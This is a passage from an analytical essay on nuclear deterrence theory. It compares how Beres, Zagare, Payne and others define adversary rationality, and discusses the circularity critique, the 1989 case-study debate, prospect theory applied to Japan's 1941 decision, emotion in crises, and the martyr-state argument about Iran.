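This dispute affects how each side treats states with a reputation for irrationality. Some classical theorists argued that nuclear weapons would stabilise hostile relationships, and in 2012 Kenneth Waltz extended the argument to a nuclear-armed Iran and Israel. According to Zagare, theorists who favour spreading the weapons usually make an exception for "rogue states", whose behaviour they regard as borderline rational. He objects that classical theory treats all states alike, so the exception only saves its supporters from a conclusion they dislike. Perfect deterrence theory doesn't need the exception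 because it lets preferences vary, so a rogue state may simply be a Challenger that prefers conflict to the status quo.

Credibility is less straightforward in a slightly longer game, where deterrence can succeed even though the Defender would never choose to fight. If the Defender resists, the Challenger has a last move, in which it either backs down or holds firm and brings on a conflict. Suppose conflict is the worst outcome for both sides. The Challenger would then back down at the last move. The Defender foresees this and would resist, since it expects to win without a war. The Challenger therefore expects that making the demand would end in a humiliating retreat, so it leaves the status quo alone.

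If only one preference changes, so that the Challenger would rather fight than back down, the Defender can no longer count on a retreat. The Defender will therefore concede, so the Challenger makes its demand, even though it still prefers the status quo to war. Beres suggested that Israel might deter some enemies by threatening them with humiliation. In this game, however, a Challenger that dreads humiliation more than war is harder to deter, because its threat to fight has become credible.

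### Several names for one opponent

Keith Payne, an American strategist at the National Institute for Public Policy, uses terms that fall somewhere between Beres's and Zagare's. He calls an opponent rational if it chooses means that suit its own goals, and reasonable if its goals and behaviour also look sensible to the observer. In *The Fallacies of Cold War Deterrence*, he argues that American planners in the Cold War treated the two as the same. They assumed that any sane challenger would be deterred from a severe provocation, because carrying on would be foolish by Washington's standards.

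Opponents differ in what they consider rational or reasonable, which is the basic reason Payne (2026) gives in *Fundamental Deterrence Challenges and Tailoring* for "tailoring" deterrence to each of them. Even allies with the same ideology can differ. Castro and Khrushchev both wanted to advance socialism, but they disagreed about whether it was reasonable to use nuclear weapons against the United States (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025). Each could have been rational in Zagare's sense.

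Other writers have described the same kind of opponent by its preferences. The American strategist Daniel Ellsberg, who lectured on blackmail in 1959, spoke of abnormal payoffs, and the political scientist Roseanne McManus writes about extreme preferences. All five writers would recognise the dictator with the relic as this kind of opponent if his preferences are consistent.

| Writer | Description of the dictator | Standard of comparison |
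|---|---|---|
| Beres | Irrational | A state that always puts its collective survival first |
| Payne | Rational but unreasonable | The goals and behaviour that the observer finds sensible |
| Ellsberg | Has abnormal payoffs | The payoffs that most people would have in his position |
| McManus | Has extreme preferences | The preferences of more typical leaders |
| Zagare | Rational | His own goals, whatever they are |

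Beres's label keeps an old association between survival and reason. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes an influential 1950s view that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be "suicidal and hence irrational". Beres can accept this inference because he defines rationality by survival, whereas Zagare could accept it only for actors who prefer to survive.

A policymaker who hears an adversary called "irrational" may conclude that threats are useless, which Beres himself denies, while "rational" may suggest that the usual threats will be enough, which does not follow from Zagare's definition. Payne's phrase is clumsier but is a better warning because it conveys both that the opponent can calculate and that its calculations may lead to strange conclusions. Its use still depends on who is judging, since a government in Tehran could apply the same phrase to one in Washington.

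Payne and Zagare agree about rationality but disagree about weapons. Because opponents value different things, Payne wants the United States to be able to threaten a wide range of assets, including hardened and defended targets, and concludes that it needs a larger and more varied arsenal than its critics favour. Zagare supports minimum deterrence, arguing that once a threat would do the Challenger enough harm, threatening more does not make deterrence more likely to succeed and may make the threat less believable. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Payne is mainly concerned with the variety of possible targets and Zagare with the amount of damage. But a planner has more reason to follow Payne when an opponent's values are unknown, since knowing them would often make a smaller arsenal sufficient.

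### The charge of circularity

If an actor may have any goal, an observer can find a goal that fits whatever the actor does. Suppose a ruler attacks and loses his capital. The observer concludes that he valued glory above the city. If the ruler had stayed at home, the observer would have concluded the opposite. The observer judges him rational in either case, without learning how to deter him.

The political scientist Fred Lawson criticized perfect deterrence theory as circular, and Zagare accepted the criticism. Zagare wrote that the definition of instrumental rationality "is indeed a tautology, albeit a most useful one". He considered it useful because it lets an analyst connect decisions with goals. It presumes that leaders act for reasons and not at random.

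This is a fair defence of the assumption as a research method. An analyst who assumes that an attack had a purpose will look for one, and may find something the attacker was afraid to lose. But a tautology cannot be evidence that threats will work. Anyone who argues that Iran's leaders are rational and that retaliation will therefore deter them has added a claim about what those leaders want, and the definition does not support that claim.

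Zagare may also have conceded too much. The transitivity requirement has some empirical content, because an observer could in principle see a ruler choose settlement over war, war over occupation, and occupation over settlement. A defender of the theory could reply that the ruler had changed his mind between choices, or that the second occupation differed slightly from the first. The observer can rule out these replies, and so test the theory, only by assuming that preferences last for a while and describing the outcomes before the choices begin.

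Another line of criticism denies Zagare's claim that the assumption presumes very little about human behaviour. *Subvert the Dominant Paradigm* (2023), by the political scientist Brian Rathbun, argues that rationalism is a paradigm like any other, and perhaps an ideology, and that those who work within it tend not to notice this. The criticism has some force against backward induction, which requires the Challenger in the two-move game to know the Defender's preferences and expect the Defender to act on them. This assumes a good deal more than that players have a purpose, although Zagare and Kilgour also study games in which players are unsure of each other's preferences.

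### Predictions when the goals are fixed first

Analysts can avoid circularity by stating the adversary's goals before it acts, and the two-move game then gives definite predictions. Suppose the evidence shows that a Challenger prefers the status quo to conflict and knows that the Defender would fight. The Challenger should then refrain, and an attack would count against the theory.

Some of the theory's claims remain safe even then. Zagare holds that deterrence always fails without a capable threat, but this follows almost directly from the definitions. If a Challenger prefers both winning and conflict to the status quo, it has no reason to accept the status quo. As support, he cites a finding that states tend to be more capable than their targets when they start conflicts. "Capable" there appears to mean militarily strong, which is different from being able to make a threat that hurts.

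The more interesting predictions depend on the analyst's assumptions. Zagare compares this to two economists who use the same model but recommend opposite policies because they expect different rates of growth. He and Quackenbush similarly reached different conclusions about national missile defence. Quackenbush applied perfect deterrence theory and concluded that missile defence can make deterrence more stable. Zagare thought that an American system would probably undermine stability in the long run if it antagonised Russia or China. He says that the conditions in any particular case are an empirical question, which the theory does not settle.

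*Rational Deterrence Theory*, a 1989 critique by Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, argues that deterrence theorists made poor assumptions about what adversaries want. They usually assumed that states that start conflicts were gamblers seeking gain, but case studies suggested that such gamblers were relatively uncommon. Zagare and Kilgour avoid part of this criticism by letting the Challenger's preferences vary, but they then have to find out what those preferences are.

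Quackenbush tried to do this on a large scale. For a test published in 2011, he assembled a set of relationships between states and constructed measures of what each state wanted, which Zagare calls perhaps the most daunting step in testing any theory of rational choice. He then compared the theory's predictions with what happened and found that the record generally supported them. This answers the charge that nobody can test the theory. It is weaker evidence about a ruler with a relic, because measures that apply to many states are likely to miss a single state's peculiar goals.

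An earlier test avoided measuring each state's goals directly. Paul Senese and Quackenbush reasoned that a settlement imposed by the winner leaves only one side to deter, while a negotiated one leaves two, so imposed settlements should last longer. They examined 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992 and found that imposed settlements did last longer. Vesna Danilovic's work on threats made to protect allies suggests a way to judge credibility in advance. She found that a state's interests in a region predicted the outcome much better than its bargaining tactics did, and an outsider can often identify those interests before a crisis begins.

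Zagare's case studies are less persuasive as tests. He attributes the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis to Khrushchev's belief, formed before the Americans announced their blockade, that they were ready to remove the missiles by force. He may well be right, but he knew how the crisis had ended when he chose this explanation, and he himself describes such studies as limited evidence.

Knowing every player's goals would not always be enough to predict the outcome. When players are uncertain about each other's preferences, perfect deterrence theory usually allows several equilibria, which are combinations of strategies and beliefs that give no player a reason to change course. One of them always preserves the status quo, but others may include a limited conflict or an all-out war.

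The best way to learn what a particular adversary wants may be to ask people who know it well. Elkus reports that the game theorist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita often consults experts at length before he decides what the actors in his models want. But Payne warns that knowledge of an opponent is always incomplete, and that an opponent's response to a threat can vary with the stakes and circumstances of a confrontation. An analyst who correctly identified a ruler's preferences in peacetime would still need some reason to think they would be the same in a crisis.

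## The view that leaders' preferences are too unstable to count on

Several political scientists who study the psychology of leaders doubt that planners often have such a reason. Robert Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Rose McDermott argue that sane, intelligent leaders regularly make inconsistent choices. Beres treats consistency as normal and attributes inconsistency only to mad leaders, who he thinks are rare, while Zagare's models assume that leaders choose consistently. If the critics are right, many failures of deterrence involve leaders whom neither Beres nor Zagare would call mad.

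Jervis (1989) argued in *Rational Deterrence* that even where the rational theory fits, it does not specify a leader's values and beliefs, which only empirical research can discover. Zagare accepts this point. But Jervis also argued that many findings from historical cases are incompatible with rationality, because leaders' behaviour is "often inconsistent".

The evidence for this view covers three different problems. A leader may misread a threat, choose differently when only the wording of the options changes, or come to want something else under the pressure of a crisis. Misreading a threat is an error in the leader's beliefs and can leave the preference ordering unchanged.

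### Misreading the threat

Knopf (2013), in *Rationality, Culture and Deterrence*, a report for American defence planners, traces misreadings of rivals to expectations and wishes. Jervis emphasised expectations, which lead a government that thinks its rival is weak-willed to explain away a good deal of contrary evidence before changing its mind. Lebow emphasised wishes, such as those of a leader who is losing support at home, needs a victory abroad to stay in power, and so has a motive to believe that the other side will back down.

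Stein found wishful thinking in Egypt's decision to begin a war of attrition against Israel in 1969. Egyptian leaders thought it very unlikely that Israel would respond by bombing targets deep inside Egypt, but it did. Even more strangely, in May 1967 the Egyptian war minister, Shams al-Din Badran, estimated that his forces could cope if the US Sixth Fleet intervened on Israel's side. In *Rational Deterrence Theory*, Lebow and Stein ask whether reasoning like Badran's is a pathology that the theory can set aside or a systematic error that defeats it.

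Neither case shows that Egypt's leaders lacked a consistent ordering. They could have ranked the status quo, a limited war and a heavy defeat in the same order throughout, but misjudged which of these their actions would bring. Zagare's reply about procedure applies to such misjudgments, and also to Sadat's decision to fight Israel from a position of weakness in 1973, which Stein traces to a belief that continued inaction would be worse for Egypt.

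Wishful thinking creates one difficulty that the reply leaves out. In the condition for deterrence, the leader's estimate of *p*, the chance of punishment, is separate from his utilities. But a leader who hates the status quo may persuade himself that the threat is a bluff. Making his position worse then raises the probability of punishment needed to deter him and lowers his estimate of *p*. Sanctions meant to reinforce a threat could weaken it in both ways. Such a leader departs from expected-utility theory, which keeps beliefs separate from desires, even if his ranking of outcomes is transitive.

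It is hard to predict who will make these mistakes. Some research suggests that people decide more carefully as the stakes rise, while other research suggests that stress makes them decide worse. Knopf cites Kennedy, who proceeded cautiously during the Cuban missile crisis, and Stalin, who seems to have had a nervous breakdown when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Knopf concludes that the early psychological work mainly taught planners that deterrence can fail even when the threat is credible.

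### The 1989 debate over case studies

In January 1989 the journal *World Politics* published a symposium on whether history had refuted the rational theory. Lebow and Stein argued that it had, and called deterrence theories accounts of "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments". They found few of the gain-seeking gamblers whom deterrence theorists expected. They also found leaders who calculated in much the way the theory describes but acted contrary to its predictions, because their calculations depended on factors the theory omits, such as domestic politics.

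Most of the cases behind these conclusions were failures of deterrence. Lebow chose failures because they produce crises, and afterwards memoirs and official inquiries, whereas a success may leave no trace. He acknowledged that some of the factors he found in failures might also be present in successes.

Because of this weakness, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, called these tests of the theory "so biased as to be useless", though they valued case studies as a source of ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that threats deter 90 of 100 would-be attackers, and that a historian studies only the ten who attack anyway and finds serious misperception in eight. The historian cannot learn from those ten cases that deterrence worked nine times in ten, or tell whether misperception caused the attacks. If 72 of the 90 who held back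 had also seriously misperceived the situation, the rate would be 80 per cent in both groups, and misperception would not explain why some attacked and others did not.

Even deciding which cases are failures is difficult. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island held by the rival US-backed government on Taiwan. Achen and Snidal point out that one study counted the crisis as a success for deterrence, another as a failure, and Lebow left it out because he did not think it acute enough.

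Achen and Snidal's objection defeats any claim about how often deterrence fails, or how often psychology is to blame. It has less force against the claim that some sane leaders choose inconsistently, since one well-documented case would establish that. But like Zagare, Achen and Snidal held that the theory does not require leaders to calculate consciously, and they disagreed with each other about whether leaders do. A record of choices that no single preference ordering could produce would count against the theory, but historians rarely have one, because a leader seldom faces the same choice twice. They were equally strict about evidence on their own side, warning that a rational explanation of a decision is not supported merely because nobody has rebutted it.

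Paul Huth and Bruce Russett tried to avoid the bias by collecting successes as well as failures. They found that in 58 crises where one state threatened another and a third promised to defend the target, the defender's threat succeeded in 34, or almost 60 per cent. Lebow and Stein reviewed the same cases and accepted only ten as genuine tests of deterrence, with at most two clear successes. Even Lebow and Stein's strongest success was doubtful because, as Huth and Russett replied, the United States kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964 by threatening to suspend economic aid, with no threat of force.

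The two sides had used different evidence. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour such as statements and troop movements, while Lebow and Stein wanted documents showing that the attacker seriously meant to attack and the defender to defend. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that this difference alone does not account for the result. Two states might each consider challenging a defender. One expects the defender to give way. The other thinks the defender will probably fight, and challenges only because it values the prize highly. If the defender then issues a threat, the first state is surprised and may withdraw, while the second learns little new and presses on. Among crises that have already begun, the most credible threats will therefore tend to fail most often. By setting aside cases with less credible threats, Lebow and Stein kept the ones in which threats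 were most likely to fail.

Lebow and Stein attributed the low success rate to psychological biases in challengers. Fearon shows that challengers with stable preferences and sound reasoning would produce a similar pattern, so the record of crises cannot show whether leaders' preferences are stable. The critics' best evidence of instability comes from the laboratory, where an experimenter can offer people the same choice twice.

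### The same outcomes as gains and as losses

Jervis drew on experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In 1979 they published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States* (Kobayashi 2025), an article in the journal of Japan's naval staff college, introduces the theory with two choices that Kahneman used. Most people would rather receive $900 for certain than have a 90 per cent chance of receiving $1,000. When the same amounts are losses, most prefer to gamble, accepting a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to avoid a certain loss of $900.

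Prospect theory explains this pattern with four assumptions:

- People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually their present position.
- Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, so losing $1,000 does not feel much worse than losing $900.
- A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.
- People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, so the 10 per cent chance of losing nothing looks better than it is.

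The two choices do not yet show inconsistency, since gaining $900 and losing $900 are different outcomes and a person may reasonably treat them differently. A clearer example is an experiment in which some people heard that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation, and others heard that 10 per cent die. The facts were the same, but far more people in the first group chose the operation. A preference ordering ranks outcomes, so a change of wording should not change it.

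The same thing can happen to a ruler who faces a threat. Suppose he and a neighbour both claim 100 districts. If he does not attack, a settlement gives him 50. If he attacks, he gets all 100 if the neighbour gives way and none if the neighbour fights. For simplicity, assume that he values a gain at the square root of the number of districts gained and a loss at minus twice the square root of the number lost, and that he weights each outcome by its probability. He may measure gains and losses from zero, because he holds none of the districts now, or from 100, because he thinks of them all as already his.

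| The ruler counts from | Value of refraining (50 districts) | Value of attacking unpunished (100) | Value of attacking and being punished (0) | Chance of punishment must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the districts | 7.1 | 10 | 0 | 29% |
| All 100 districts | −14.1 | 0 | −20 | 71% |

If he thinks there is an even chance that the neighbour will fight, he accepts the settlement when he counts from zero and goes to war when he counts from 100. His choice reverses even though the possible outcomes, measured in districts held, are the same under either description. He gambles when counting from 100 because losing the first 50 districts lowers the value he places on the outcome by 14.1, while losing the next 50 lowers it by only another 5.9. The greater pain of losses doesn't explain the gamble, because every outcome in the second row is either a loss or no change, and doubling all the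 losses leaves their proportions the same.

This ruler does not fit Beres's categories well. He is not mad, because his ordering is transitive whichever way he counts, and an opponent who knew his reference point could predict what he would do. But his preferences are unstable, though he may not realize it, and Beres holds that threats can deter an irrational enemy only if that enemy's hierarchy of preferences is "fixed".

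Zagare could restore consistency by describing the outcomes more fully. Accepting 50 districts after expecting none would then be a different outcome from accepting 50 after expecting 100, and the ruler could rank the two differently. This is legitimate, but it is circular unless the analyst identifies the ruler's reference point before the ruler acts.

Prospect theory gives limited help with this. Kobayashi notes that it explains how people evaluate options once they have a reference point, but has no comparable theory of how they adopt one. The reference point is often the status quo, but Knopf adds that it can also be a past glory, a future ambition or what a rival has. Some cases are easier to judge. A country that has recently lost territory or a regime with a serious internal threat to its survival will almost certainly see itself as facing losses.

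Analysts who can identify the reference point can draw practical conclusions. *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, by Jeffrey Berejikian (2002), reworks three standard deterrence games, replacing the assumptions of rational choice with those of prospect theory. Knopf draws two lessons from work of this kind. The first is that a moderately credible threat may be enough to deter an adversary content with its position, but one that already expects to lose will need much stronger evidence that the threat is real. The second is that a harsh or unexpected threat may convince a contented adversary that it is about to lose something, and so make it more willing to gamble.

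These experiments do not establish that a head of government would reverse a choice as readily as the participants did. Some participants chose consistently, and leaders might be more like them, through selection or practice. Economists have compared skilled decision-makers to athletes, who perform as if they had solved equations of motion that they may never have learned. Jervis thinks the comparison fails for statesmen. An athlete plays the same shot thousands of times and sees at once whether it worked. A president may face only a few nuclear crises or none, each unlike the last, and may never find out whether a threat was what restrained the other side, so he has little chance to correct bad habits of choice. This explains why experience might not help, but it does not establish how large the effect of framing is among leaders.

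### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Critics of the rational theory often cite Japan's attack on the United States, an enemy with far greater industrial power. Wintrobe (2023), in *Why Did Japan Attack Pearl Harbor?*, quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's judgement that the decision was "simply not explicable in rational terms". Prospect theory offers an explanation that does not assume Japan's leaders were mad.

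By the autumn of 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and the United States had cut off its oil. On 26 November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, sent Tokyo a note demanding, among other things, that Japan withdraw its forces from China and Indochina. Japan decided on war on 1 December. Kobayashi concentrates on the army, which he thinks really made the decision, and reduces its choice to full withdrawal from China or war with the United States. He thinks a rational army would never have chosen war, because Japan would very probably lose and then have to leave China anyway, after suffering enormous destruction.

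In Kobayashi's account, the army chose war because it saw withdrawal as a certain loss. Since 1931 it had been trying to secure resources in Manchuria and then in the rest of China, and it had responded to each disappointment by committing more. By the end of 1940 it had 27 of its 49 divisions in China, although it considered the Soviet Union the greater danger. In 1938 its general staff had planned to reduce the force if the war was not over by 1940, but it gave way to commanders in the field. Resentment of American immigration laws and of an international order led by Britain and the United States also made withdrawal humiliating.

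The best evidence for this reading is a speech that General Hideki Tojo, the prime minister, gave at a conference in the emperor's presence on 5 November. Arguing against withdrawal, he listed the million men Japan had sent to China, well over 100,000 bereaved families and wounded, four years of hardship and tens of billions of yen, and said that all this must bear fruit. On a strict expected-utility view, these losses should not have counted, because Japan could not recover them by either course. Still, Tojo was trying to persuade his colleagues, and he may also have feared how the army and the bereaved would react to a withdrawal, which a rational leader should consider.

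Ariel Levi and Glen Whyte applied prospect theory to this decision before Kobayashi did. They analysed the records of meetings between the government and the military high command from July to December 1941, and found that how risky a policy the leaders recommended varied with the reference point they used. Kobayashi objects that Levi and Whyte treated officials with different interests as a single decision-maker, and that because they looked only at the months of deadlock, they could not separate aversion to losses from pressure within the group to agree. Officials who already wanted war also had reason to describe peace as a loss, so the association between their language and their advice does not show which came first.

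A plain expected-utility account explains the decision about as well. Suppose the army gave a utility of 100 to a short war that let Japan keep its position in China, 0 to total defeat, and 10 to withdrawal. War was then the better choice if the army put its chance of success above 10 per cent. If withdrawal had been worth 80, the threshold would have been 80 per cent. Kobayashi's argument that a rational army would have withdrawn depends on ranking withdrawal well above defeat, yet his own evidence suggests that the army thought withdrawal nearly unbearable. Military planners also hoped that a heavy first blow would persuade the Americans to settle, which was a bad mistake in their beliefs rather than in their preferences.

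Scott Sagan, quoted in a HistoryNet article on the attack, also judged Japan's decision rational by the usual standard, which includes a consistent set of values. He found that leaders in Tokyo had debated at length between "two repugnant alternatives". Russett (1967), in *Pearl Harbor*, saw little use in asking whether Japan was rational, and recommended studying which parts of the decision and which alternatives its leaders considered. The leaders knew they were gambling. According to Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, they thought the attack gave them their best chance of survival, and Tojo told Prince Konoe, his predecessor as prime minister, that a man sometimes has "to jump, with his eyes closed, from the veranda of Kiyomizu Temple".

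The two accounts differ about what the army would have done if it had reached the same choice by another route. If Japan had never sent troops to China and had been offered the position that the Hull note would have left it in, prospect theory implies that the army might have accepted, whereas an army that cared only about final outcomes would still have gambled. Historians cannot test this, so the case shows that prospect theory can explain a decision for war, but not that the theory is needed to explain it. Kobayashi goes too far in calling the decision inevitable from the standpoint of prospect theory, since he acknowledges elsewhere that the theory describes only general tendencies.

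The accounts agree more closely on policy. In both, a more frightening threat might have made little difference, while better terms might have helped, either by raising the utility of peace or by letting the army see peace as something other than defeat.

### Emotion in a nuclear crisis

Framing changes a leader's choice by changing how the leader sees the options. Emotion may also change what the leader wants, and McDermott and Reid Pauly think this helps explain how nuclear threats work at all. A leader who ranks nuclear war last cannot credibly threaten to start one. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". He compared the two states to climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge and frighten the other with the risk of a slip.

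Pauly and McDermott object that an accident starts a nuclear war only if somebody decides to respond to it. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-armed missiles. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not control either event, but they could still decide what to do next, and they chose not to escalate. Other leaders might have acted out of rage or panic. Since no leader can be sure how another will react under such strain, each has reason to fear a response that would make no sense as a calculation.

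Even a small chance of such a reaction can deter. Suppose a challenger assigns a utility of 100 to winning a concession, 60 to the status quo and −3,900 to nuclear war. By the usual formula, it will refrain if it thinks the chance of nuclear war is above 40 in 4,000, or 1 per cent. A defender that would certainly concede when calm can therefore deter this challenger if the challenger sees more than a 1 per cent chance that anger will overcome the defender's judgement. Zagare complained that classical theorists made the same state rational and irrational by turns, and Pauly and McDermott in effect reply that people do alternate in this way.

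Their article illustrates a theory with historical examples but does not test it. The mechanism they call a loss of self-control includes panic and madness, but also false alarms and mistakes about the enemy's intentions. In 1962, for example, American radars that technicians had hurriedly turned to face south were liable to report missiles that did not exist. A leader who retaliated because of such a report might have had the same preferences as before but acted on a false belief.

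Angry retaliation does not always show that a leader's preferences have changed. One leader may always have ranked revenge above survival and say so in peacetime. Another may rank survival first until bombs fall on the capital, and only then care more about revenge. The first has a stable ordering that a planner could learn in advance, while the second has one transitive ordering before the attack and another after it. Both would strike back, so the act alone would not distinguish them. The difference matters a good deal to anyone asking whether leaders have an ordering that lasts through a crisis, but it hardly matters for Pauly and McDermott's purpose, because the other side's uncertainty is enough to produce the fear.

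Emotion can also support consistent choice. Knopf reports that most specialists no longer treat feeling and reason as opposites, because people rely partly on their likes and dislikes to decide which outcomes are better. Problems arise when those feelings change quickly. Fear tends to make people cautious, whereas anger makes them readier to take risks and less concerned about consequences. A threat may therefore work if it frightens its target, but bring on the attack it was meant to prevent if it angers the target instead. Pauly and McDermott stress that leaders differ greatly in how well they control these reactions. The same threat may thus restrain one leader and enrage another.

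## Whether a consistent ordering is enough for threats to work

Threats of punishment may fail to deter a leader even if his preferences last through a crisis and form a complete, transitive ordering. A fanatic who wants to destroy his neighbour and is indifferent to everything else has such an ordering, but no punishment could take away anything he minds losing. Beres and Chain are therefore too quick to infer from such an ordering that threats can deter even an irrational leadership.

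### What a threat needs besides an ordering

Deterrence requires an adversary to prefer not attacking over attacking and perhaps being punished for it. A threat can create that preference only if four more conditions hold.

A threat can work only if the adversary values something that the deterring state can harm. Most governments have cities, armies and oil terminals to lose, but a terrorist group may have almost none of these. States also differ in how much they have to lose. Beres observes that North Korea is weaker than the United States but "also has less to lose", because it has nothing like America's allies, world standing and commitments in many regions.

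The threatened loss must also outweigh the gain, even after the adversary discounts the loss for the chance that it won't be imposed. A thousand-dollar fine harms a bank robber but will not deter a robbery worth a million dollars.

The adversary must then believe the threat, which even a perfectly rational enemy may fail to do if it miscalculates.

Finally, the adversary must believe that restraint will spare it. Castro doubted this in 1962, and some analysts think Iran's leaders doubt it too. An article in Small Wars Journal attributes Iran's refusal to give up uranium enrichment under pressure to a belief that compromising with a heavy-handed power shows weakness, which "invites destruction". A government that believes this may take a harsher threat as further proof that giving way is dangerous.

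Sometimes no foreign power can offer the necessary assurance. The political scientist Steven David asked whether rational Iranian leaders might launch a nuclear strike if their own people were about to overthrow them. The American Conservative's *One of the Worst “Martyr-State” Arguments Yet* calls this a silly question. David's scenario may be a poor guide to Iran, but its logic is sound as far as it goes. If a ruler expects to lose his office and his life within days, a foreign enemy's threat to take them adds little, and that enemy cannot promise to save him from a revolution. To deter him, the enemy would have to threaten something he still expected to keep, such as his family or his country.

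### A ruler with three values

An invented ruler shows how these requirements interact. He values victory for his cause at 10, his movement's survival at 8 and his country's survival at 6. The movement has branches abroad and could outlive the country. He adds up the values of whatever he expects to have at the end. If he does not attack, he keeps the country and the movement but gets no victory, for a total of 14. He is sure that an attack would bring victory, so an unpunished attack gives him 24.

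His enemy threatens to destroy the country. If he attacks and the enemy carries out the threat, he still has the victory and the movement, worth 18 together. That is more than the 14 he gets by not attacking, so he attacks even if he is certain that his country will be destroyed.

The enemy now threatens the movement as well. If he puts the chance of losing the movement at *p*, attacking yields 10 + 8(1 − *p*), or 18 − 8*p*. This is less than 14 when *p* is above one half, so he refrains if he thinks the enemy can probably reach the movement.

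| What the ruler expects | Attacking yields | Refraining yields | Does he refrain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of the country if he attacks | 18 | 14 | No |
| Certain loss of the movement if he attacks | 16 | 14 | No |
| Certain loss of the country and a chance *p* of losing the movement if he attacks | 18 − 8*p* | 14 | If *p* is above 50% |
| Certain loss of both if he attacks, and a chance *q* of losing both if he refrains | 10 | 14 − 14*q* | If *q* is below about 29% |
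| Certain loss of the country if he attacks, with only a chance *s* of victory | 8 + 10*s* | 14 | If *s* is below 60% |

His ordering is the same in every row. What changes is the threat, the assurance or the defence he faces.

The second row complicates Beres's advice to threaten something that an irrational enemy values more than national survival. This ruler values his movement more than his country, but threatening the movement alone fails because he values victory more than either. Only a threat to both can outweigh victory.

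In the fourth row, the threat is as severe and as certain as it can be, but he still attacks if he thinks refraining carries a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. When the threat is weaker, he needs a stronger assurance that refraining is safe. If he thinks attacking carries a 75 per cent chance of losing the movement, attacking yields 12, and he refrains only if he puts the danger of refraining below about 14 per cent. In the last row, denial succeeds without harming the movement.

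Simple addition ignores, for example, the possibility that the movement might be worth much less to him if the country were gone. A threat to the country would then be stronger than it looks here. But even with refinements like this, an analyst couldn't tell from his ranking alone whether the threat would work.

### A cause that outranks everything else

Suppose the same ruler gives his cause lexical priority. He now compares any two courses of action by their chance of victory, and considers the country and the movement only when the chances are equal. The ordering is complete because he can rank any two courses by their chance of victory or, if they tie, by his other values. It is transitive in the same way as alphabetical order, in which a word that comes before a second word also comes before every word that follows the second.

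An adversary who puts any increase in his chance of victory ahead of avoiding punishment can have a transitive ordering, but that ordering violates continuity, so there is no threshold at which punishment deters him. If attacking offers a chance of victory and refraining offers none, he attacks, no matter how severe the punishment is or how certain he is of receiving it.

Lexical priority is different from valuing the cause very highly. Suppose he valued victory at 1,000 instead of 10 and went back to adding. If an attack had a 1 per cent chance of success and he was certain to lose both the country and the movement, it would be worth 10, and he would still prefer the 14 he gets from refraining. The ruler with lexical priority would launch that attack even if the chance of success were one in a million.

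Denial can still stop him, though it may have to be almost perfect. If he thinks his cause is hopeless unless he attacks, any defence that leaves the attack some chance of success also leaves him a reason to try it. If he thinks the cause has a 20 per cent chance without an attack, defences that cut the attack's chance to 15 per cent are enough. If the two chances are equal, his lower values break the tie, and the threat against his country works again. An enemy therefore has some interest in letting him hope to win by peaceful means, though this policy is awkward if he hopes for the enemy's disappearance.

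He will also refrain if he learns that attacking would harm the cause. If an attack has a 30 per cent chance of bringing victory but the retaliation would end any hope of a later one, and waiting offers a 35 per cent chance, he will wait. He may even respond to a threat against his country, because a revolution usually needs a state to run it, arm it and pay for it, and destroying that state would damage the cause he ranks first.

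An adversary whom no punishment can deter must therefore do more than put his cause above everything. He must also think that the cause can do without anything his enemies can destroy. A secular revolutionary would find this hard to believe, but someone who expects God to finish the work might not.

### The martyr-state argument

Bernard Lewis, a Princeton historian of the Middle East, gave the best-known argument that Iran's rulers were adversaries of this kind. He made it in *On the chances "MAD" would deter Iran from using nukes*, which comes from his August 2006 article in the *Wall Street Journal*. He asked whether mutual assured destruction (MAD), the expectation that a nuclear attack will bring equal destruction in return, would restrain a nuclear-armed Iran.

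Lewis considered two reasons why Iran might not attack Israel. One was that the attack would almost certainly wipe out the Palestinians too. Lewis thought this would not trouble the Iranian government, which he compared to the terrorists who bombed American embassies in East Africa in 1998 and killed many Muslim passers-by. According to Lewis, such bombers believe they do their Muslim victims a favour by sending them straight to heaven.

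The other reason was Israeli retaliation. Lewis thought that an ideal of martyrdom had already weakened this deterrent, and that an apocalyptic belief weakened it further. He wrote that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad and his followers clearly believed that the final struggle between good and evil had begun. Israel National News quotes his conclusion that for people who think this way "MAD is not a constraint; it is an inducement". He repeated the word "inducement" in his interview with Horovitz, *‘The Iranians do not expect to be attacked’*.

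Calling destruction an "inducement" is a stronger claim than lexical priority. A ruler who ranks his cause first would still rather keep his country if he could win either way. The ruler Lewis describes counts his people's destruction as a gain, so a more credible threat makes attacking more attractive. Lewis adds that such believers expect general destruction at the end of time anyway, which removes any reward for restraint. Someone could hold these beliefs without being confused or inconsistent. If Iran's leaders held them, threatening retaliation would not deter them, and building more weapons would not help.

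John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, made a simpler version of the argument to Congress. He testified that a theocracy that values the hereafter above life on earth is unlikely to respond to classic deterrence, which rests on "ending life on Earth for the aggressor" (quoted in Gizmodo's *No, Iran Is Not an Apocalyptic Nuclear Cult*). But a believer who cares most about the hereafter has a strong reason to avoid an act he thinks God forbids. The American Conservative complains that writers on Iran notice only the most alarming religious teachings and never ask whether other teachings might restrain the government.

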